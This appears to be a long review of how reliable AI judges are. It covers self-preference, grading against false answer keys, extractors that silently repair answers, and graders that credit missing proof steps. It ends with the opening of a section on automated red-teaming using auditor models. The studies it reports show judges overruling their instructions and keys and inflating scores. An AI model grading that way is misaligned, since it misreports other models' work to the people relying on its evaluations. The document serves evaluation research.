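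Being able to solve the problem doesn't fully protect a judge from superficial cues. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote wrong answers to factual questions so that they cited invented studies and experts. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct, plainer answer 78.8% of the time, which rose to 90.6% when the prompt warned it about false signs of authority. It was far less sensitive to confident wording and professional formatting, where its accuracy was 99.0% and 97.6% respectively.

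### When a judge prefers its own answers

Self-preference can look like self-solving. A judge that picks its own answer over another model's may favour its own style, or it may have solved the problem again, reached the same conclusion and picked the answer that matched.

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models judge their own answers against those of seven other models in maths, factual knowledge and programming. These tasks have checkable answers, so the researchers could separate justified preferences from harmful ones.

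Models that solved more tasks preferred their own answers more often, but they were also better judges. The correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.80 in maths, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in programming. In maths, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 96.6% of the time.

When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong maths answer with another model's correct one, it preferred its own 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answers when those were wrong. Reasoning at length before the verdict made this less likely. Reasoning seems to help more here than with blank replies, probably because the judge has two real answers to check and no answer key to agree with.

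Self-preference is only part of what the 86% measures. A judge that got a problem wrong once will probably get it wrong again, and it would then favour any answer with the same mistake, whichever model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how often the judge prefers a wrong answer from another, equally capable model. If a judge picked its own wrong answers 70% of the time and the other model's wrong answers 65% of the time, only the 5-point difference would count as self-preference.

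Some self-preference seems to remain when researchers control for ability. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied judges that mark answers against a list of criteria. The bias weakened when the models compared had similar ability, but it never disappeared, and more reasoning didn't reduce it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares only answers of equal quality, so a judge has no good reason to prefer its own.

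Whether a judge appears to favour its own answer can depend on the measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it. Terra placed its own answer above 93.7% of competing answers, but scored it about 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did. Terra was probably a strict marker in general, so the raw scores hid its preference. Even the rankings can't show that a judge favours an answer for being its own, because a judge that has a medical fact wrong will both include the error in its answer and reward it when judging.

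The evidence that judges favour other models from the same company is weaker. *Legal Research Bench* reports no such leniency among its GPT, Claude and Gemini judges, and notes that each judge agreed least with human experts on models from its own provider. Low agreement could come from leniency or strictness, so it doesn't show whether the judges favoured those models.

For the retailer, self-preference is mostly a problem if the judge is one of the models it compares. Yin and colleagues found little sign that Claude Opus 4.6 favors its own verdicts. Its accuracy in reviewing an earlier verdict changed by at most 0.8 points depending on whether the prompt attributed that verdict to Claude or to another model.

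## What do judges do when the answer key contradicts what they believe?

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that whoever wrote the key for the lamp item miscounted the days and wrongly concluded that the shop should refuse the return. A judge that counts the days itself will get a different answer. If it grades by the key anyway, it fails a small model that counted correctly. If it grades by its own count, it passes that model, but the score then depends on the judge's knowledge instead of the answer key.

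Overruling the key helps in this case, but it does harm when the judge is wrong. If the retailer has just extended its returns period to 45 days and the judge learned the old 30-day period in training, it may mark a small model wrong for correctly applying the new rule.

### Grading against a false key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts on purpose by putting wrong answers in the key. One question asked who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original key was Gianluigi Buffon. In a "random swap" the researchers replaced him with the answer to an unrelated question, Joyce John II. In a "plausible swap" they used a believable mistake written by GPT-5, Jens Lehmann. They also had a model write a full-sentence candidate answer for each name, and each judge then graded four pairings:

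| Answer key | Candidate answer | Verdict that follows the key |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct |

A verdict counted as accurate if it followed the key, even when the key was false. The researchers computed each judge's accuracy with the original keys and with the swapped keys, and called the difference the accuracy gap. A judge that ignored the key and always graded by the true answer would score 100% with the original keys and 0% with the swapped ones. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% with both.

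The tests covered 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four datasets (NQ-Open and PopQA for general knowledge, SciQ for science, and FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time). With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1% for GPT-4o and from 99.4% to 98.1% for GPT-5.

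The accuracy figures hide two opposite kinds of error, which show up when the two pairings with a swapped key are separated. These are the results for random swaps on SciQ:

| Judge | Passed answers that matched the false key | Passed true answers that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 18.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
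| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, as if an answer had to match both the key and the model's own knowledge. The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B, which reasons before responding, usually accepted an answer that matched either one.

So a judge's beliefs can raise or lower a score. Suppose the key is right on all 100 items of a test, but the judge firmly believes a different answer on 10 of them. The target model gets 70 items right, including 7 of those 10, and on the other 3 it gives the answer the judge believes. A judge with GPT-4o's rates from the table would accept only about 1 of the 7 correct answers, for a score of about 64. A judge with the small thinking model's rates would accept nearly all 7, along with 2 of the 3 wrong answers, for a score of about 72.

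Losses were more common than gains among these judges. All ten non-reasoning judges accepted fewer than half of the answers that matched a randomly swapped SciQ key. But real conflicts are usually less far-fetched than a random swap, so the effect on an ordinary test should be smaller.

### Whether stronger judges do better

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models become more capable. This is true only if "more capable" means larger. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap was 23.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, 30.4 for the 32-billion version and 24.2 for the 72-billion version.

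But the same experiment shows a large improvement with thinking that the paper's conclusion leaves out. On NQ-Open, Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.5% to 69.7%, while its thinking version fell only from 98.7% to 91.5%. Size also seemed to help among the thinking versions, since the gap on SciQ was 40.0 points for the smaller one and 13.8 for the larger one. GPT-5, the most robust judge, is also a reasoning model, but it is newer and stronger than GPT-4o in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

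Asking an older model, GPT-4o, to explain its verdict step by step did not have the same effect. Its gap on SciQ with random swaps grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 explanations in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had overridden the key. In one, the key and the candidate answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but GPT-4o rejected the answer on the grounds that it should have been Shere Khan.

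Other prompts helped little. Explicitly telling the judge to use only the key and no outside knowledge cut the gap to 34.1 points. Examples of correct grading with swapped keys left it at 49.2, and a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts left it at 65.4. Step-by-step reasoning did help with plausible swaps, reducing the gap on PopQA from 10.9 to 2.3 points. The researchers tried these prompts only on GPT-4o, so they may work better on newer judges.

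### Why a judge ignores the key

Lee and colleagues blame the judges' own knowledge, and they tested this by swapping in keys that the judges believed. They asked each judge the questions, picked those where its answer differed from the original key, and made its answer the new key. For example, when a question asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o's answer, "secularism", replaced the original key, "separationism". On NQ-Open, the accuracy gap almost vanished, so changing the key evidently doesn't confuse a judge that believes the new one.

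The result is less decisive than it seems, because the judge had disagreed with the original key on these questions. Yet it graded about as accurately with that key as with the one it believed, so disagreement alone doesn't make a judge abandon the key. The judge probably has to be confident that the key is wrong, and "separationism" is a much more reasonable key than Joyce John II.

Other results from the experiment fit this explanation. The gap was larger for facts that never change than for those that change quickly, and larger when the false key named a famous person.

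A judge with no prior belief may readily follow a false key. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check the values AI agents put into tool calls, such as the ID of a rental car. In one test, they hid the source of the correct value from the judge and left a wrong value visible. All four judges tended to score the wrong value above the right one. No judge could have learned the right ID in training, so it had only the visible text to rely on. Order numbers in the retailer's test are similar.

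### GPT-5.2 and conflicting passages

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), a study of how models answer questions, seems to contradict the good result for GPT-5. The researchers first established what each model believed, then gave it passages that agreed or conflicted with that belief. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible conflicting passage than with one that agreed. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible conflicting one.

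GPT-5.2 relied too much on its own knowledge in one task and too much on the passage in the other, but in both it was answering questions rather than judging answers. The researchers tested judging only with GPT-4o, on 50 answers. Its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.90 between the humans. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the key was "Yes". The candidate answer was also "Yes", but it recommended sandpaper and motor oil, as the passage had. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its instructions were to ignore such errors if the main answer matched.

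Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be even more biased as judges. The GPT-5 results indicate the opposite, at least for short factual answers. The two studies probably got different results because they used different tasks. A judge with a short key mainly compares two pieces of text, and Sun and colleagues found that conflict mattered little when a model only had to copy a sentence from a passage. The steep drops for GPT-5.2 may be more relevant to long answers, where the judge has to interpret the key as well as compare it with the answer.

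### Judges that trust the key too much

In a different experiment, GPT-5.2 relied too heavily on false answer keys when judging. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The judges had no solution, the correct one, or one with a deliberate error, such as a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. The table gives the judges' average error relative to human markers, as a share of the available marks.

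| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

Every judge did worse with a false solution than with none. On five questions worth several marks, all five judges gave zero to answers that human markers had given full marks. The judges may have deferred more to the solution because the prompt told them to compare answers with it and to be strict, and because they gave marks without writing out any reasoning.

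Much of the apparent reversal from the GPT-4o results comes from what each study counted as an error. When a judge rejects a true answer that contradicts a false key, Lee and colleagues count the rejection as right because they score against the key, while Yeadon and colleagues count it as wrong because they score against human markers. GPT-4o also rejected 85.5% of such answers on SciQ. Its large failure was with answers that matched the false key. These would have been rare in the physics study, because GPT-3.5 would seldom have made the same mistake as a corrupted solution by chance.

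A correct key can also slightly mislead a judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores for agents' tool calls with scores computed by a program. Showing the judges the correct calls reduced agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspect that these judges relied too heavily on the key instead of judging for themselves.

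### The case for overruling the key

A judge that always follows the answer key will repeat the key's mistakes. In a case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a software bug had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent under test detected the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong.

Answer keys also go out of date. One benchmark from 2023 still gives China as the most populated country, although India has since overtaken it. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of those questions had outdated keys. Models lost the mark for giving the current answer on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures are approximate because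 the automatic search for current answers was right only about 90% of the time.

Errors in answer keys can spread because developers build new benchmarks from old ones. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some wrong labels to earlier datasets that nobody had corrected.

Models often disagree with answer keys that are right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions where at least half the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. An automated verifier checked about 1,000 of these and found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. The rest were unclear, or both answers were wrong. Replacing the key with the models' answer every time would have corrected it for 238 questions and made it wrong for 653.

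The way answers change with model ability is better evidence of a wrong key. Land compared 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged items that stronger models were more likely to get "wrong". Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. This is accurate enough to guide a review, but it doesn't justify letting one judge change the key on its own. Some flagged items have no single right answer, and two judges might overrule different keys, so models graded by different judges would in effect take different tests.

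### When to follow the key, and how to flag doubts

The judge should normally pass an answer that matches the key, even if it doubts the answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that grading 624 answers against the key wrongly passed only 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the key was incomplete. A match is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, and more reliable than a mismatch.

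The judge should also follow the key on facts it can't know, such as a company's private rules, and on recent changes it may have missed. A test may use false facts on purpose, for instance to check whether a model follows the documents it receives.

If the key is incomplete, the judge needs more information. The same study looked at 26 answers that the key-based labels marked wrong but human annotators found factually correct. Judges with only the key gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that could also consult retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Retrieved facts are a better supplement than the judge's memory because other people can inspect them.

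In all these cases the judge can report a disagreement without acting on it. It can give one verdict on whether the answer matches the key, which determines the score, and a separate, reasoned opinion on whether the key is right. For the lamp, it would mark a correct reply as not matching and note that 5 March to 2 April is 28 days. Someone at the retailer could then check the count, correct the key and regrade every target model.

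Benchmark developers already use parts of this design. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a model sees each question, its key and some sample answers, then classifies the question as valid or names the type of fault, with a short reason. Human experts make the final decision. In a trial on 100 primary-school maths problems, the experts found about 30 faulty items. About one had a wrong key, and nearly all the others had grading problems, such as failing to recognise an equivalent answer. Asking for a reason therefore keeps the reviewer from changing a key when the grading method is at fault.

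*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) gives judges three options when a correction differs from the key: the key is better, the model's version is better, or both are valid. If two judges agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, people decide. This saves human time, but two judges with the same false belief could overrule a correct key without anyone noticing.

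Nobody appears to have tested whether giving a judge a separate place to record doubts also makes it follow the key more faithfully. The experiment by Sethi and colleagues gives some reason to think it might, since requiring a model to state whether a retrieval had worked nearly eliminated its false answers. A tester could test this with swapped keys, which also work as a routine check on a judge.

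## Do graders give credit for work the target model never wrote?

Before a reply can be graded, a program or a model has to extract the final answer from it. Suppose a customer returns a £40 lamp, and the retailer's policy deducts a £5 collection fee. The small model explains this correctly but then writes "40 − 5 = 45, so your refund is £45." A program that takes the last number in the reply would return 45, the wrong answer that the small model gave. A model asked to copy out the final answer might instead return 35, because it followed the reasoning and corrected the arithmetic. The judge then correctly matches 35 to the answer key and passes it, and a person who checks only the extracted answers will see nothing unusual.

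### Repairs while reading out the answer

*Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) gives an idea of how much such repairs could add. It describes an agent that extracts details such as the parties and the expiry date from contracts. A second model, given the same contract and instructions along with the agent's values, returned a score and a corrected value for each field. The agent's values were correct 73.3% of the time and the grader's 80.5%. On hard cases, the figures were 61.1% and 76.6%. If the grader's values had been reported as the agent's, the agent's score would have risen by about 7 points overall and more than 15 on the hard cases.

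The grader made these corrections openly because Han and Jalagam had asked for them, and it could also read the contract. An extractor that receives only the reply has less information to use. The figures therefore show how large an unnoticed repair could be, but not how often one happens.

Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, tested ten models on formal logic and had GPT-4o convert their replies into a standard format for a program to grade. They checked 100 of these extractions and found one clear error, where GPT-4o missed a change the tested model had made partway through its answer, and one ambiguous case, where GPT-4o copied a malformed formula without fixing it. GPT-4o did not improve on the tested model's reply in either case.

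The check is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4o also did the first round of checking. It flagged five extractions, and a human then looked at those five and ten of the other 95. The human found no errors in the ten, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26% among the unflagged extractions. In three of the flagged cases, the reply contradicted itself, and the human considered GPT-4o's reading reasonable. Unnoticed help is likely to occur with contradictory replies, since an extractor that can produce the right answer may pick the version that matches it.

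*LogicSkills* also shows how an extractor should handle a reply that contains no answer. After extra training on other tasks, a small Llama model often failed to choose any of the six options in a problem. GPT-4o recorded these replies, 39% of the total, as indeterminate, and the small model scored 21.3%. If GPT-4o had answered those problems itself, the score would have been about 54%, since it gets about 85% of such problems right.

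Fixed rules for extracting a model's answer can't repair it, but they can fail to find it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three extraction rules to the same 1,319 replies from Qwen3-8B to primary-school maths problems. The score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending only on the rule.

A model that extracts answers may also complete unfinished replies. When Verma limited replies to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), 59.2% of them reached the limit and accuracy was 51.55%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 93.18%. A strong extractor could finish many of the cut-off calculations and raise the 256-token score close to the higher figure. That score might be close to what Qwen3-8B can do with more room, but a weaker target would get the same help without having the ability.

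A tester can combine the two methods by having a model quote the sentence that contains the answer and a program check that the sentence appears word for word in the reply. If it doesn't, the result is "no answer found". In the lamp example, the number 35 appears nowhere in the reply, so the repair would fail this check. Hiding the question and the answer key also makes it harder for the extractor to work out what the answer should have been.

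### Reading a missing lemma into a proof

Long answers give a grader more room to help, because it has to decide how much of the work is there. Suppose a test asks for a proof that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6 for every whole number *n*, and the target model writes:

*n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), so it is a multiple of 6.

The conclusion is true and the algebra is right, but the proof omits the lemma, a smaller result used to prove a larger one, that explains why the conclusion holds. The lemma is that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 6, because at least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3. If the marking scheme gives 3 points for the algebra and 4 for the lemma, the proof earns 3 out of 7.

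A grader who knows the lemma can go straight from the algebra to the conclusion without noticing the gap, and give the proof a 7. The target model may have known the lemma too, or it may have just repeated a statement that was given as true in the question. The grader can't tell which from the written proof, which is why a marking scheme gives points for what is on the page.

Graders differ in how much they let a solver leave out. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges with human experts on university-level proofs. In complex analysis, the experts accepted routine steps that the solver had left implicit, and some judges were harsher. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V3's grades in that subject averaged 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's averaged 0.15 below. The human experts were filling in the gaps, which was correct under their grading standard.

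### How far graders over-score weak proofs

In most other comparisons, graders give weak proofs too much credit. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Human experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. OpenAI's o3 then graded them, once with only the problem and once with a reference solution and a marking scheme as well.

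Without reference material, o3 scored proofs worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too high. For proofs worth 5 to 7, its grades were 0.8 points lower than with the material. So removing the material narrowed the range of grades as well as raising the average.

o3 gave one proof, for a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition, 7 points without the material and 1 with it. It called the proof "essentially correct" the first time, but with the material it noticed that an inequality in the argument fails for some values. Its mistake was accepting a false step more than filling a gap. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 largest disagreements and found that 80% involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation and fundamental logical errors.

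The problem was worse for some graders when the proofs came from weaker models. In a smaller test, two small models wrote proofs for 36 problems. At least 70% of the proofs were worth zero points, and the average grade was below 1. Without reference material, GPT-4o's grades were off by 3.9 points on average. Most of that error must have been over-scoring, because a proof worth zero can't be graded too low. For o3, reference material reduced the average error on these proofs from 1.8 points to 0.5.

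Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had it grade competition proofs from 0 to 7 without a reference solution. It over-scored proofs worth 0 to 4 and graded better ones more accurately. On a set of proofs from the 2025 olympiads, it came within one point of the human grade only 31.7% of the time. Giving every proof the most common grade would have come that close 56% of the time.

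Mahdavi and colleagues interpret this as a "tendency to credit incomplete outlines". An outline names the main steps without proving them, so giving one full credit would be much like supplying the missing lemma. But they infer the tendency from the pattern of grades, and a grader that was generous with everything short of a complete proof would produce the same pattern.

*QEDBENCH* shows how such errors affect a pass rate. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, counting a grade of at least 0.9 as a pass. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false pass rate, at 38.0%.

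As a judge, DeepSeek-V3 had an overall pass rate of 72.2%, the closest to the experts'. This was partly luck. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed, and these errors partly cancelled out. With those error rates, the measured gap between two solvers' pass rates would be only about 48% of the true gap. A tester who compared only the judge's overall pass rate with the experts' would miss this.

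### Marking schemes and proofs that get too little credit

Giving graders reference material removes much of the over-scoring but introduces other errors. Ma and colleagues' best grader takes the median of five grades from o3, which is given a reference solution and a marking scheme each time. It over-scored 10.8% of proofs by more than one point and under-scored 12.2% by more than one point.

Some of the low grades went to proofs that started badly and then recovered. In one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote incorrect equations, began again and reached a valid solution. Human graders marked only the final argument, but the automatic grader also penalised the abandoned attempt. In a geometry proof, o3 mislabelled one point, and the grader treated everything that depended on it as unjustified. The grader filled in too little here, since a human would easily read past the wrong label.

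The grader could also mistake a fatal error for a small omission. DeepSeek-R1 based another proof on the claim that a certain expression is never negative. The claim is false, so unlike the proof with the missing lemma, this one could not be fixed by adding a lemma. The grader treated the claim as true but unjustified and gave partial credit.

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. The table shows o3's average results on the 0-to-7 scale, where a positive bias means it gave too many points.

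| Material given to o3 | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Ma and colleagues report that the original marking schemes worked best. With these, o3's average error was 0.96, compared with 1.16 using new schemes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.20 using new schemes by o3. The paper's label for the original schemes, "human", is misleading because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those too. The human experts had graded with the original schemes, but not with the new ones. The result therefore shows that a grader agrees better with people who work from the same scheme, not that people write better schemes.

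Undeserved credit can also come from the grading scheme itself. Experts who reviewed early drafts of the schemes complained that many gave partial credit for stating a lemma or formula without proving it, and they considered this the most important fault to fix. A grader that follows such a scheme will credit an unproved lemma even if it doesn't fill in the missing proof.

The reference solution carries a different risk, because a grader that sees the missing steps may read them into the proof. All six graders in the main comparison gave higher grades with the scheme and the solution than with the scheme alone, by between 0.3 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 0.8 points (GPT-4o). This improved o3's grading, which had been too strict, but four of the others had already been too generous. The solution may have helped the graders recognise valid steps that the scheme did not mention. They may also have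 given credit for steps that appear only in the solution, and the averages can't distinguish the two.

Mahdavi and colleagues try to make better use of reference solutions by matching them to the proof. Their system groups known solutions by approach, picks the group closest to the proof, and breaks a solution from that group into its main ideas. It then divides the 7 points among those ideas and grades the proof. The resulting grades agreed with human graders better than grades from a single request did.

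Simply telling a judge to be strict about missing derivations may have less effect. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking scheme that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. Its correlation with the experts barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and they conclude that the judge largely ignored the new rules. But the experts had graded by the first scheme, so a judge that followed the second should have agreed with them less, and the comparison can't show which scheme the judge was using.

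### Student work and model answers

The clearest example of a grader supplying a missing step comes from a school exam. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 answers by high-school students to 14 maths problems. Each model saw the reference answer with points for each step. In one problem, a student had to choose conditions that determine a triangle and then find its area. The student wrote that *a* + *c* = 6 and that, by the law of cosines, all three sides were 3. The area was correct, but the student left out the algebra leading to the sides and several other required steps.

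The expert gave 9 points out of 14 and Gemini 3 Pro gave 14. Gemini flagged that the student had not written out the algebra, but gave credit for it on the grounds that mentioning the law of cosines "implies this step was performed". In another case it treated a fragment of a derivation as a complete alternative method and gave 7 points where the expert gave 1.

Gemini's grade was off by at least two points on 28.7% of all the student answers. When a second person regraded 50 of the answers, no grade differed that much from the first expert's. The judges' instructions may explain part of this. The judges were told to focus on mathematical understanding rather than formatting, and to give credit for correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better. A judge could take that as permission to overlook an unwritten step.

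Mao and colleagues also had small language models answer the same problems in the role of a student. Every judge graded these synthetic answers more accurately:

| Judge | Off by two or more points, real students | Off by two or more points, synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

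They suggest that students make less predictable mistakes than models do. The right-hand column is the relevant one for evaluating models, and its values are still high. The left-hand column shows the risk of testing a judge on one kind of answer and using it on another.

One comparison in law had the opposite result. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) studied written solutions to German law exams. A good solution names the legal rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and concludes. Fluent writing can hide a missing third step, which is comparable to a missing lemma in a proof.

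Nagl and colleagues asked whether a judge could replace one of five human reviewers. For each reviewer, they compared how well the judge and that reviewer agreed with the other four. A judge met the standard if it did well enough against at least half of the reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini did well enough against three of the five on human-written solutions but against none on model-written ones. All six judges did worse on the model-written solutions.

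This is weak evidence of a real difference. The comparison covered 45 solutions, and only 15 came from a model working alone. The judge needed a statistically significant result for each reviewer, which is harder to get from a small sample. Even on human-written solutions, the uncertainty range for the judge's success ran from 15% to 95% of reviewers. Across all 45 solutions, the judge's grades were on average within 0.01 points of the reviewers' on a 100-point scale, so the failure doesn't show that the judge was lenient.

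### Leniency, fluency or gap-filling

A grade can be too high for several reasons. A lenient grader notices the missing step but deducts too little. A grader with a fluency bias rewards confident, well-organised writing without checking the argument closely. A grader that fills gaps supplies the missing step itself and treats the proof as complete. Only the last is substitution, but all three raise the score, so comparing final grades, as most of these studies do, doesn't distinguish between them.

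Some of the results suggest why a judge gave too much credit. In two of Mao and colleagues' exam cases, Gemini named the student's main mistake but still gave far too many points. In one, it gave 11 out of 14 where the expert gave 2. That looks like leniency, because Gemini had found the mistake.

*QEDBENCH* reports some evidence of a fluency bias. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max were slightly more generous to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were only about 0.16, and GPT-5.2 Pro did not show the effect. Mao and colleagues had a model rewrite 72 badly misgraded student answers in a textbook style without changing the mathematics. In 88.9% of cases the grade was still off by at least two points, so untidy presentation was probably not the main cause of those errors.

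The evidence on gap-filling is mixed. If gap-filling were the main cause of over-scoring, over-scoring should be worst on problems the grader can solve, since it can't supply a step it doesn't know. Ma and colleagues found the opposite. Without reference material, o3 over-scored by 1.4 points on problems it couldn't solve, while on problems it could solve, it gave 0.9 points less than it did with the material. This suggests that o3 mostly accepted bad arguments rather than completing good ones. But problems that o3 couldn't solve also tend to get weaker proofs, which have more room for over-scoring, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

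Mao and colleagues came closer to testing gap-filling directly. They told Gemini to continue an incomplete or unclear answer in the student's own direction before grading it, but not to give credit for the continuation. The share of grades that were off by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 33.9%. Another prompt, which told Gemini to verify each step first, raised the share to 34.8%, so the increase may have come from the extra work both prompts required before grading rather than from the continuation itself.

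### Deleting one step

A better experiment would delete one necessary step from each complete proof and test whether the grade falls. This compares each proof with itself, so differences in difficulty and writing style mostly cancel out.

In the example about multiples of 6, the full proof earns 7 points and the version without the lemma earns 3, so the grade should fall by 4. If the grader gives 7 and then 6, it has given back three of the four points that should have been lost, or 75%. This percentage is easy to compare across graders and problems. In competition proofs the expected fall may be smaller. Mahdavi and colleagues' human graders gave the equivalent of 4 or 5 out of 7 to a proof that omitted one non-trivial part.

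The proof must still read naturally after the deletion. If a later line still cites Lemma 2, the grader may assume that the lemma exists somewhere. Human experts should also grade both versions, without knowing which is which, because they too may consider the step too obvious to need writing down. The grader's drop in score can then be compared with the experts' average drop.

Deleting a step would show that a grader gives undeserved credit, but not why. For that, the experiment needs other versions of the same proof. One replaces the step with a false one, and another keeps every step but uses plain, clumsy wording. The three explanations predict different results:

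| Change to the proof | Lenient grader | Grader with a fluency bias | Grader that fills gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the step, keep the style | Falls too little | Hardly falls | Hardly falls if the grader knows the step |
| Replace the step with a false one | Falls too little | Hardly falls | Falls if the grader notices the conflict |
| Keep every step, make the wording clumsy | Stays the same | Falls | Stays the same |

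Real graders will probably show a mixture of leniency and other causes. Asking the grader to quote the passage that proves each step would help separate them, because a lenient grader should be able to report that the passage is missing.

Another test is to compare grades with and without the reference solution. If a missing step lowers the grade by 3 points when the grader has only the marking scheme, but by 1 when it also has the solution, the grader is probably taking the step from the solution. This would also help explain why the graders in Ma and colleagues' study graded more generously when they had a reference solution.

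The maximum grade of 7 can make a lenient grader look as if it filled in missing work. A grader that adds a point to everything still can't give the complete proof more than 7, so the grade will fall by 3 instead of 4 for the incomplete version, even though the grader filled in nothing. Some of the proofs should therefore start below 7 for an unrelated reason.

The retailer can run a small version of this test on replies about returns. A complete reply says that the lamp arrived on 5 March and that 2 April is 28 days later, so the return is within the 30-day limit. The shortened reply leaves out the count of days. It should lose some points if the test gives points for explaining the decision, but both replies should pass if the test grades only whether the shop accepts the return.

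## In automated red-teaming, whose behaviour is being measured?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before anyone else does. In the automated version, one model, the *auditor*, invents a scenario and holds a conversation with the target model, which a judge then scores for bad behaviour. The auditor resembles the simulated customers in tests of agents, except that its job is to make the target fail.

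In red-teaming, the target may get blamed for something the auditor wrote or the judge read into the conversation, just as it may get credit in a capability test for work it didn't do. This makes a safe model look dangerous, and if it happens to every model in the comparison, the results can't show which is safer.

### From single questions to staged conversations

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later work. It tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller version of it, trained as a classifier, predicted whether each reply was offensive.

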